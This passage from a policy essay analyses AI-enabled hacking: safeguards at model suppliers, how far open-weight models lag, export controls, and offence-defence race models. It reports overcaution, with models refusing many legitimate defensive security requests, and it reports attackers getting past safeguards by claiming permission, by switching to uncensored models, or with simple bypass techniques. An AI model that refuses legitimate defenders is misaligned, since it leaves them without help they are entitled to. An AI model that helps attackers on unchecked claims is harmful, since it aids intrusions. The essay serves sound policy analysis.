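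The logs suggest that suppliers are poor at keeping attackers from misusing their models. Most of the time an attacker simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Biasini found no sophisticated tricks. One model objected to helping the operator of a denial-of-service attack (which floods a website with traffic), but only after he had built his tools. When a model refused to help another attacker, he switched to an uncensored one and got what he wanted. People also evade the controls on who can access the models. A later Google report describes middlemen who sell anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems that register many accounts to exploit free trials.

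A company that accepts an attacker's unsupported claim of permission is neglecting a check it could make, and a rule could require that check. But no further effort by the company will stop an attacker who switches to a model on his own computer. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that state-sponsored hackers did this after AI companies banned them. Once a comparable model is free to download, better checks at the companies mainly affect people who lack the skill or hardware to run it, or who don't bother.

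There may be many such people. Biasini found that novices used AI to build malicious tools that worked but were limited, and struggled to improve them, while experts built far more capable ones. CyberScoop, describing Anthropic's findings, reports that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Both may be right if the lone criminals in Anthropic's cases were already fairly competent. But if AI does raise weak attackers to that level, denying them an easy commercial service is more useful than Saxe suggests.

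Anthropic also says that only one of its misuse cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This could be because these newest models have tighter safeguards, because people had only had access to them for a short time, or because misuse went unnoticed.

Foreign developers also depend on suppliers, though less obviously. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that competitors can use distillation to acquire another company's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and that the copies lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to copying. But if copying saves competitors as much as Anthropic claims, a company that detects and blocks it can slow down a developer that the company's government has no power over.

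### Do restrictions weaken defenders?

The Hugging Face investigation is the clearest example. The company wanted AI to reconstruct the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware, and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, but adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Bianco, who also works for Cisco Talos, goes further, saying that the switch delayed the response and that most organisations lack the expertise to make it at all.

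Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, using 2,390 real examples from a competition in which American college students defend computer networks. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off its weak points) and 34.3% of requests for help with analysing malware. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defensive agent, unlike a student, cannot rephrase a refused request.

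Refusals hinder defenders, but these figures don't show how many more attacks succeed as a result. The paper suggests that models refuse because a request resembles harmful text, regardless of the user's purpose or authority. A defender who pastes in malicious code may therefore get a refusal, while in Biasini's logs an attacker who says he has permission gets help. The two studies used different requests, and perhaps different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that poorly targeted safeguards can weaken defenders while doing little to stop attackers.

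Companies could instead check who their customers are and give known defenders a less restricted service. Ondrejka supports this, but he admits that an intruder can steal a defender's login. He also concedes a sceptic's point that a responder needs the same skill to reconstruct an attack as the attacker needed to build it. Checking customers would reduce the disadvantage to defenders without removing it, and small organisations might find the checks burdensome.

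### A formula for the trade-off

A simple formula puts these effects together:

expected harm = attempts × chance of obtaining the capability × chance of success × damage per success

Punishment mainly lowers the number of attempts. Gatekeepers lower the chance of obtaining the capability, defences lower the chance of success, and resilience lowers the damage.

Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, half of the attackers obtain the capability, one in ten of those succeeds, and each success costs $10 million. Expected annual harm is 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $50 million. A restriction that halves access reduces it to $25 million. But if the same restriction also takes tools away from defenders and so doubles the attackers' chance of success to 0.2, expected harm returns to $50 million. In general, if a restriction multiplies access by a and the chance of success by s, it reduces harm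 only when a × s is less than 1. A restriction that cuts access by 10% therefore increases expected harm if it raises attackers' chance of success by more than about 11%.

Averages can hide which attackers a rule affects. Suppose 80 of the 100 attempts come from criminals who need a commercial account, of whom 30 get one, and 20 come from groups that already have a downloaded model. As before, 50 attackers have the capability and the harm is $50 million. A rule on suppliers that halves the criminals' access leaves 15 of them and all 20 of the others, and harm falls to $35 million. But if the rule also weakens defenders, all 35 remaining attackers benefit. If their chance of success rises from 10% to more than about 14.3%, total harm exceeds the original $50 million.

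Nobody can yet estimate s with confidence, because counts of refusals don't measure it. Access also isn't all or nothing. An attacker who loses the best model may fall back on an open-weight one from some months earlier. He still has a model, but his chance of success is lower, so the restriction still does some good.

### The version that survives

The claim that rules bind only those who comply is false wherever an attacker needs something from a supplier that complies. It holds up well for attackers who can run a downloaded model or build their own. Limiting what law-abiding companies may sell does little to stop such attackers and may deprive defenders of useful tools, so protection has to come mostly from defence.

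| Actor and supply route | What rules can do | Does the argument hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals using commercial accounts or resellers | Make suppliers check customers, watch for abuse and close accounts | Mostly not, while no comparable model is free |
| Criminals running a downloaded model | Reach other suppliers they need, such as banks | Largely, as regards access to the model |
| Foreign states and developers with their own models | Slow copying and limit access to hardware | Largely, though rules may buy time |
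| Firms that cheat quietly | Raise the chance of detection and the size of the penalty | No |
| Careless developers and users | Set clear requirements and check them | No |

A criminal who rents a model can move from the first row to the second once someone publishes an equally good one. Until then, the publisher is also a gatekeeper, and a law could forbid the release. But the law would have to bind every developer able to make an equivalent model, including those abroad, because one release is enough to supply everyone.

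## How long can restrictions hold back an AI capability, and at what cost?

A criminal who can't get an account with an AI company can wait until somebody publishes an equally good model. Tests in 2026 suggest that this wait is roughly four to seven months for hacking ability. Restrictions may be able to lengthen it, but they also take useful models away from people who mean no harm, and that loss grows the longer a government tries to keep a capability scarce.

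### Why old capabilities get cheap

Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target concerns the best models at any given time, whatever they can do. For example, a government might want to limit how many countries can build the most advanced systems, and it can concentrate on the few organisations with enough money and chips. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid, which stays dangerous after the frontier has moved on.

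Training the best model costs more each year, but matching an older one costs less. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a good laptop a couple of years later. The GPT-3 figures that Bernardi and colleagues cite imply that the cost of matching that model fell tenfold in two years. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $10 million to match after two years, $1 million after four and $100,000 after six.

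By the same arithmetic, a restriction on chips has a limited effect. Suppose a rule doubles the price of computing for the developers it targets. If costs fall tenfold every 24 months, they halve in 24 × log₁₀ 2, or about seven months, and the developers' costs are then back to what they were before the rule. Even a tenfold price rise would delay them by only two years. These numbers are illustrative, because the rate comes from one old model and one company's advertisement, but at any steady rate of decline, a given price rise delays developers by a fixed amount of time.

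Toner compares this with a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Each year they would watch more people and catch a smaller share of the bomb-makers.

### Three pillars of non-proliferation

Her main target is Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They borrow three measures from the control of weapons of mass destruction:

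- Compute security means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Governments would monitor shipments and keep inventories, and the chips could report their own location.
- Information security means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft.
- Safeguards on the models themselves would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

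Hendrycks and colleagues deal with rivalry between great powers separately, through mutual threats of sabotage, so it would be unfair to judge the pillars by whether they stop China. But a Chinese company that publishes a strong model also gives terrorists access to it without their having to steal the weights. They can then remove the safeguards, and they need far fewer chips to run the model than to train one. The pillars can therefore work only if every capable developer keeps its weights private. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all nations have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI, which is a reason to hope for such restraint but doesn't guarantee it.

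Toner thinks each pillar may be useful. But she objects to trying to indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading, because she expects this to be ineffective and to damage freedom.

### The adaptation buffer

What she proposes instead is to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Good forecasting can start that time sooner, so in effect:

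buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Toner suggests lengthening the time between the first warning of a capability and its wide availability. Limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for some months, delay wide availability, while better forecasting provides earlier warning. For example, companies run uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards a biological weapon. Toner judged in 2025 that the warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. A month of earlier warning gives defenders as much extra time as a month of delay, without restricting anyone's access.

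Toner doesn't claim the buffer will be long enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or the operators of power grids and water systems might take too long to change their practices. Somebody might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave little or no buffer. She confines the argument to people misusing AI, since she is much less hopeful that societies could adapt to losing control of AI systems smarter than humans.

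### How long is the wait now?

The British government's AI Security Institute published the most detailed measurement, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. Some tasks were suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge, and others for an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was five months behind. In the institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

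The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on their own. One simulated corporate network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute treats this as weaker evidence than the results from short tasks, because it has fewer such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would fare against a well-protected company. However, the results could understate what the open models can do, because the testers made no special effort to get the most out of them, as an attacker might.

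Open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which might make up for some of V4-Pro's weakness.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. The model's overall abilities were closer to those of a six-month-old model.

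A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, measures how well a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

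But these scores overstate the advantage of having an ordinary account with an American company. CAISI ran its capability tests on American models with some of their safeguards switched off, and the public can't use those versions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful to an attacker whose requests the closed models refuse.

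Z.ai soon had a stronger model, GLM-5.3. Although the company is committed to open weights, it held these back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release immediately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is enough to repair some flaws, but it adds only about a tenth to a five-month lag.

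Newer estimates cover GLM-5.3 itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, say that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic is a competitor with an interest in making open models look dangerous. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a slightly longer lag using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so Barry's figure seems to put it level with closed models from March or earlier, just before Mythos Preview.

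I wouldn't read a trend into these figures, because they come from different tests. They also can't show how much of the lag is due to restrictions, since developers with less money would probably trail the leaders anyway. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and nobody can observe how far behind GLM-5.3 would have been without those limits.

### What export controls can still reach

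Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a supplier or service that attackers need and rules can restrict. Weights that thousands of people have copied are not a chokepoint, but developers still need chips to train the next model, many users rely on a company to run published models for them, and the strongest models remain on their makers' servers.

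American policy has moved towards restricting chips. A rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not cover open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The fixed threshold had the weakness Toner describes, since developers learn to reach the same capability with less computing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed the category for model weights.

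The November rule added a control on rented computing. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office, says the purpose is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, roughly the capacity of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

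This could slow the training of a successor to GLM-5.3 if the government enforces it. It would not stop a gang from running GLM-5.3 itself, which takes far fewer chips than the threshold. Toner similarly argues that chip controls are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement but much more realistic against clusters of hundreds of thousands. Enforcement is also uncertain. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, Rhodium Group expects something between firm enforcement of the controls and bargaining over them with China.

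Restrictions could also target companies that host published models. According to an article in Lawfare, a legal publication, the administration has considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and imposing trade restrictions on Moonshot. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. Making hosts liable would inconvenience attackers who lack their own hardware, but they could use a host abroad. Law-abiding American customers would lose the service.

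Most developers of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Chinese government is best placed to stop them from publishing. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that China was apparently considering export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and control in a speech that month, and concludes that China hasn't yet decided how to balance them. A Chinese restriction might lengthen the lag more than anything the US government can do.

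### What prolonged restriction costs

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 is a small example of the disruption restrictions can cause. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models. Americans lost access too, because the company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), one customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its authority.

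The government lifted the order after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as a sign that such a control is hard to sustain while comparable capabilities are available elsewhere. That may be right, though the government did get a commitment to more safeguards in return.

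The order may also have sent customers towards models that no government can withdraw. Another Lawfare article reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open-weight models. These sales pitches don't show how many customers switched.

Open-weight models have uses that hosted models can't easily replace. According to UK AISI, an organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on it without fear that the supplier will change or retire it. Researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about domestic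 misuse.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about where restrictions lead. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, burdens people who aren't responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order arguably did all three. It came without warning in a secret letter and burdened a company and its customers, though nobody had accused either of an attack.

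Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for restrictions to escalate. Chip controls leave open-weight models available, so a government that is serious about non-proliferation must restrict those too. It must then restrict access to capable hosted models, which would mean licensing each release. They ask supporters of non-proliferation where they would stop, and whether they would, for instance, limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. This is a slippery-slope argument, and governments do sometimes stop halfway. But falling costs give governments a reason to add more controls, because any fixed set of controls on a fixed capability becomes less effective every year.

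Licensing would also give officials considerable power over what people may publish. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that limits on open release would be a prior restraint (a government bar on publication in advance), which American courts seldom allow. They also think that the constitutional protection of speech probably doesn't cover model weights themselves. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question unsettled and would build speech protections into any licensing system however it is resolved.

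Even people who want the government to have such powers worry about how it would use them. The law professor Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic then received what Rozenshtein calls a "standardless export letter". Private restriction also concentrates power. When Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, it decided which defenders could use the world's most capable hacking model.

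### When a short delay is worth buying

That limited release is also the best evidence for delay. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model, as Fasano and colleagues report. The count is Anthropic's own, and finding a vulnerability doesn't fix it. Still, the restriction gave defenders months to work and required no new law.

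The value of a restriction depends heavily on what defenders do with the extra time. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders get a clear warning today and need nine months to prepare, but attackers will have the capability in five months. It will then cause $100 million of harm a month until the defences are ready and $20 million a month afterwards. A restriction that delays attackers costs society $50 million a month in lost use. Each of the first four months of delay avoids $100 million of harm, so the restriction is worth its cost. Each further month avoids only $20 million, so the restriction should end after four months of delay.

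Now suppose the defenders do nothing until attacks begin. Nine bad months follow the release whenever it happens, so delaying it by a month only postpones them by a month. Each month of delay saves $20 million and costs $50 million, so even the first month isn't worth it.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time. They object to relying on restriction as the main defence, because one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could suddenly end its protection, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected other defences. This danger is real if politicians treat a restriction as a substitute for preparation. Project Glasswing suggests that a restriction needn't be a substitute, since its plan included both restriction and repairs.

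Toner suspects that many advocates of non-proliferation want something close to what she wants. When she presses them, they often favour delaying open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt, rather than preventing them permanently. Even a one-year delay would be longer than open models' current lag in hacking ability, and it would require cooperation from developers in China.

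## What decides whether a defence can beat an attack?

A delay of a few months is useful only if defenders can use it to build a defence that works. Some attacks are much easier to stop than others. A software company can fix a security flaw and send the fix to every customer, but nobody has found an adequate protection against a nuclear bomb.

The offence-defence balance is political scientists' term for how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. If a country can offset each dollar its neighbour spends on tanks with fifty cents' worth of trenches, defence has the advantage. The concept comes from Cold War studies of the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. If defence is cheaper than attack, the neighbours can restore their safety for less than the first state spent, and the arms race dies down.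 If attack is cheaper, they have more to fear and more reason to strike first.

Writers on hacking have since borrowed the term and given it several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists some of them, including how tempting it is to attack, how much damage attacks do and how much each side spends. It argues that finding ways to push the balance towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours.

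### What happens when both sides spend more

One common definition treats the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1, and overcoming $2 million of defences should take $6 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio often isn't fixed. A wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an army can go round it. Doubling the budget completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as effective. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian frontier uncovered, partly because of cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

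Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, which are known as zero-days. As long as A and D are no larger than N, the expected number of zero-days is

A × (N − D)/N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found), because the two sides will rarely have found the same ones. The number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100. Growing investment on both sides therefore favours attackers first and defenders later. The expected number of zero-days peaks when the defender has found half the flaws. This holds even if the defender always finds three times as many flaws as the attacker,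 though the peak is then only about 8.

Better AI tools have much the same effect as more investment by both sides, so in this model they help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws in their own software. Garfinkel and Dafoe still call the short-run effect of automation ambiguous, because two automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would, and an attacker gains nothing from a flaw the defender has already found.

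Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern, though it can also arise when not all of them hold. The first is that full protection at any one point stops an attack there, and the second is that stopping the attack at every point stops it altogether. The third is that the defender can protect every point if it spends enough, and the fourth is that spending less leaves gaps the attacker can use.

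Missile defence probably fails the condition about protecting every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two missiles out of ten would get through, or twenty out of a hundred. To stop every missile, the ship would need to fill the air with interceptors so densely that no missile could pass, but the interceptors would probably get in each other's way long before that. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

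The software result also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is unrealistic for any program still in development. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a pool of flaws that new code keeps refilling. Defenders can still get ahead, but only if they find and fix flaws faster than programmers introduce them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the later advantage to defenders exists only if organisations invest in defence.

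### When publishing research helps defenders

Attackers and defenders can also both use published research. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news. Drawing on arguments from computer security, critics responded that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show how easy it was.

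Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reply that such arguments work for software flaws because of features specific to software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives little protection.

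Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing a flaw is normal in computer security, the field he came from. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a government make a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

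Publishing research most helps attackers of middling ability, who can use it but couldn't have done it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". A strong intelligence service may already know what a paper contains, and an amateur may not understand it. The same applies to defenders. A large technology company, for example, gains little from the publication of a discovery it would have made anyway.

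Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI can exploit ordinary social habits, such as recognising people by voice, which can't be patched like software. Shortly before they wrote, criminals had cloned a chief executive's voice to deceive a company over the telephone.

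This reasoning applies less to today's hacking models, which look for flaws that programmers can repair. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, the case for wide access is stronger for a model that finds software flaws than for one that clones voices, as long as the repairs reach people's computers in time.

### A race between finding and fixing

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, so it leaves out what happens before a repair is in place. The model below includes that period by treating the problem as a simple race. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

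Suppose a program contains a flaw that nobody has found. Attackers find such flaws at a rate a and defenders at a rate d. If a is 0.1 a month, attackers have roughly a 10% chance of finding the flaw in any given month. After defenders find it, the fix takes a time L to install. For the defence to win, defenders must find the flaw first, which has a probability of d/(a + d). Attackers must then fail to find it during the installation, which has a probability of e^(−aL). So:

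chance that the fix arrives first = d/(a + d) × e^(−aL)

| Situation | a (per month) | d (per month) | L (months) | Chance that the fix arrives first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 45% |
| AI makes only attackers ten times faster | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3% |
| AI makes both searches ten times faster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| The same, but defenders find every flaw at once | 1 | No limit | 1 | 37% |
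| Both searches and installation are ten times faster | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 45% |

When AI makes attackers and defenders ten times faster at searching for flaws, defenders are still as likely as before to find a flaw first. They are worse off because attackers can do ten times as much searching while the fix is being installed. Cutting the installation time to a tenth makes up for this, but even a perfect search by defenders can't.

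CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page research summary, reaches a similar conclusion using a model based on historical delays. In the model, if technologies could write both attack code and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without those technologies. Attackers would gain more than defenders, who would still have to install the patches.

Getting back to 45% may not return successful attacks to their earlier number, because there may be more races between attackers and defenders. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a fourfold increase in the rates at which flaws appear, attackers exploit them and defenders patch them. In the model, attackers still exploited about 41% of flaws, but successful attacks rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. When patching didn't speed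 up, successful attacks rose to 13.23.

A successful attack can also attract more attackers. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, assume that the number of people attacking a flaw grows exponentially until someone patches it. The average number of attacks per flaw then stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders find flaws and more slowly than defenders clear the repair queue. In one example, each flaw suffers 34 attacks on average. Doubling the abilities of both sides makes the average infinite, because defenders then patch flaws fast enough but don't find them fast enough. Most flaws still attract a limited number of attacks, but rare ones stay open long enough to make the average infinite.

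That example shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, which more than triples the net growth of the attacking population. In their alternative model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. The more dependable lesson is that speeding up one stage of defence does little good if another stage is too slow.

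### Five tests for a defence

These results suggest five questions to ask about any harm:

- Are the weaknesses finite and fixable?
- Who must install the defence?
- How fast can they do it, compared with the attackers?
- How many failures can society tolerate?
- Does the defence also help attackers?

Whether searchers run out of flaws to find in a program depends partly on how they search. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, model the rate of discovery as C × t^(−α), where t is the time spent searching, C is the initial rate, and a larger α means that the rate falls faster. For fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs to make it crash, they estimate an α of about 3. Their figures imply that a fuzzer would find about 43 flaws in a typical program, nearly all of them within ten weeks. People hunting bugs for rewards, for whom α is about 0.4, would find roughly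 100 flaws in the first year and 400 in ten years, and would still be finding more.

A company can run a fuzzer until it stops finding flaws, then release the program. Lohn and Jackson warn that more creative tools could keep supplying attackers with new flaws, because a company can't run those tools until they find nothing more. Lohn and Jackson's data predate today's models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* anticipates a "discovery boom" as AI uncovers flaws that have built up over years. If most of the flaws found are old, the boom could end once defenders have worked through them, but new code will keep adding more.

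Who must install a defence can matter as much as how good it is. A website's owner can protect every visitor by changing the site's code once. Defending against voice cloning might require millions of employees to stop trusting familiar voices, or telephone companies to monitor calls, which would raise false alarms about ordinary conversations.

Defenders need to repair a flaw before attackers find it, so whether a month is fast enough depends on whether attackers need days or years. Searching for more flaws doesn't help if the people who write repairs are already overwhelmed. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that of about 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to the maintainers of open-source software, 75 had been patched by 22 May 2026. Cosandal and colleagues show that a defender with a fixed budget does best by balancing the rate at which it finds flaws against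 its spare capacity to patch them.

How many failures a system can tolerate depends on how it is built. Suppose a hospital has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. If defenders have a 45% chance of winning each race, their chance of winning all ten is about 0.03%. But if an attacker must exploit four separate flaws in a row, with a 55% chance of success at each, the whole attack succeeds only 9% of the time. (Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four zero-days in Windows.) These figures assume that the races are independent, which they often won't be, since one careless supplier can leave several flaws. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, argue that absolute security is neither achievable nor affordable, and that designers should plan for systems to keep working during an attack and recover afterwards.

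Defences can help attackers too. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch repaired. If releasing the patch in the race above makes attackers ten times faster at finding the flaw, the defence's chance of winning falls from 45% to 18%, even though AI hasn't improved anyone's search. People can also use a detector of AI-written text to select the fakes that it misses. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the fake-news-writing model Grover, reports that articles which had passed a detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of these new examples.

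*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes an economic model of AI spending in which attackers can spend money on weakening the defender's AI as well as on strengthening their own attacks. Weakening it brings a higher return the more the defender relies on AI, so a defender that starts with an advantage can lose some of it by investing more. The investment can still be worthwhile, but later spending may achieve less than the early results suggest.

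### Where the race model breaks down

The formula assumes that a fix exists. If there is none, L is infinite and the defenders' chance of winning is zero, however good they are at finding the weakness. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly weak AI model, for which defenders with a much better model still might not find a cure. An adaptation buffer doesn't help much then, unless defenders can use it to prepare protection that doesn't depend on a cure, such as protective equipment.

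Using a single delay L is also a simplification. Yun and colleagues found in data on open-source software that very long patching delays are fairly common. If one unpatched machine is enough to let an attacker into a network, L should be the delay on the slowest machine. With a = 1 per month, if that machine is patched six months late, attackers have a better than 99% chance of finding the flaw first.

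An organisation can also defend itself by dividing its network into segments, so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. Faghani suggests in his abstract that segmentation can limit the spread of an attack better than faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, but faster repair did better in his simulations. When flaws were discovered at eight times the normal rate, the risk score was 0.83 with segmentation, 0.66 with doubled repair capacity and 0.62 with both. The size of these effects depends on his assumptions, but the results don't support neglecting repairs.

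Failed attacks can make a defender stronger, which the race also leaves out. Lohn and Jackson consider a criminal who sends phishing emails to an organisation, where a single report lets the security team find all of them. If AI raises the share of recipients who fall for an email from 3% to 30%, his best chance of getting in unnoticed rises from 28% to 84%. But if automatic filters also improve enough to catch a quarter of the emails, his chance falls back to 28%, and he does best by sending only two. The defence works partly because each further attempt increases his risk of discovery.

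A defence's chance of stopping any one attack is also a poor guide when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would be excellent against credit card fraud. But if it faced 100 independent attempts to use a weapon that could kill millions, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a defence that stops about 99.99% of attempts. Reducing the number of attempts to ten would cut the chance to just under 10% with the same 99% defence, so restrictions that deter people or deny them the weapon can be worthwhile even when they are far from perfect.

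## Where have restrictions worked, and where have they failed?

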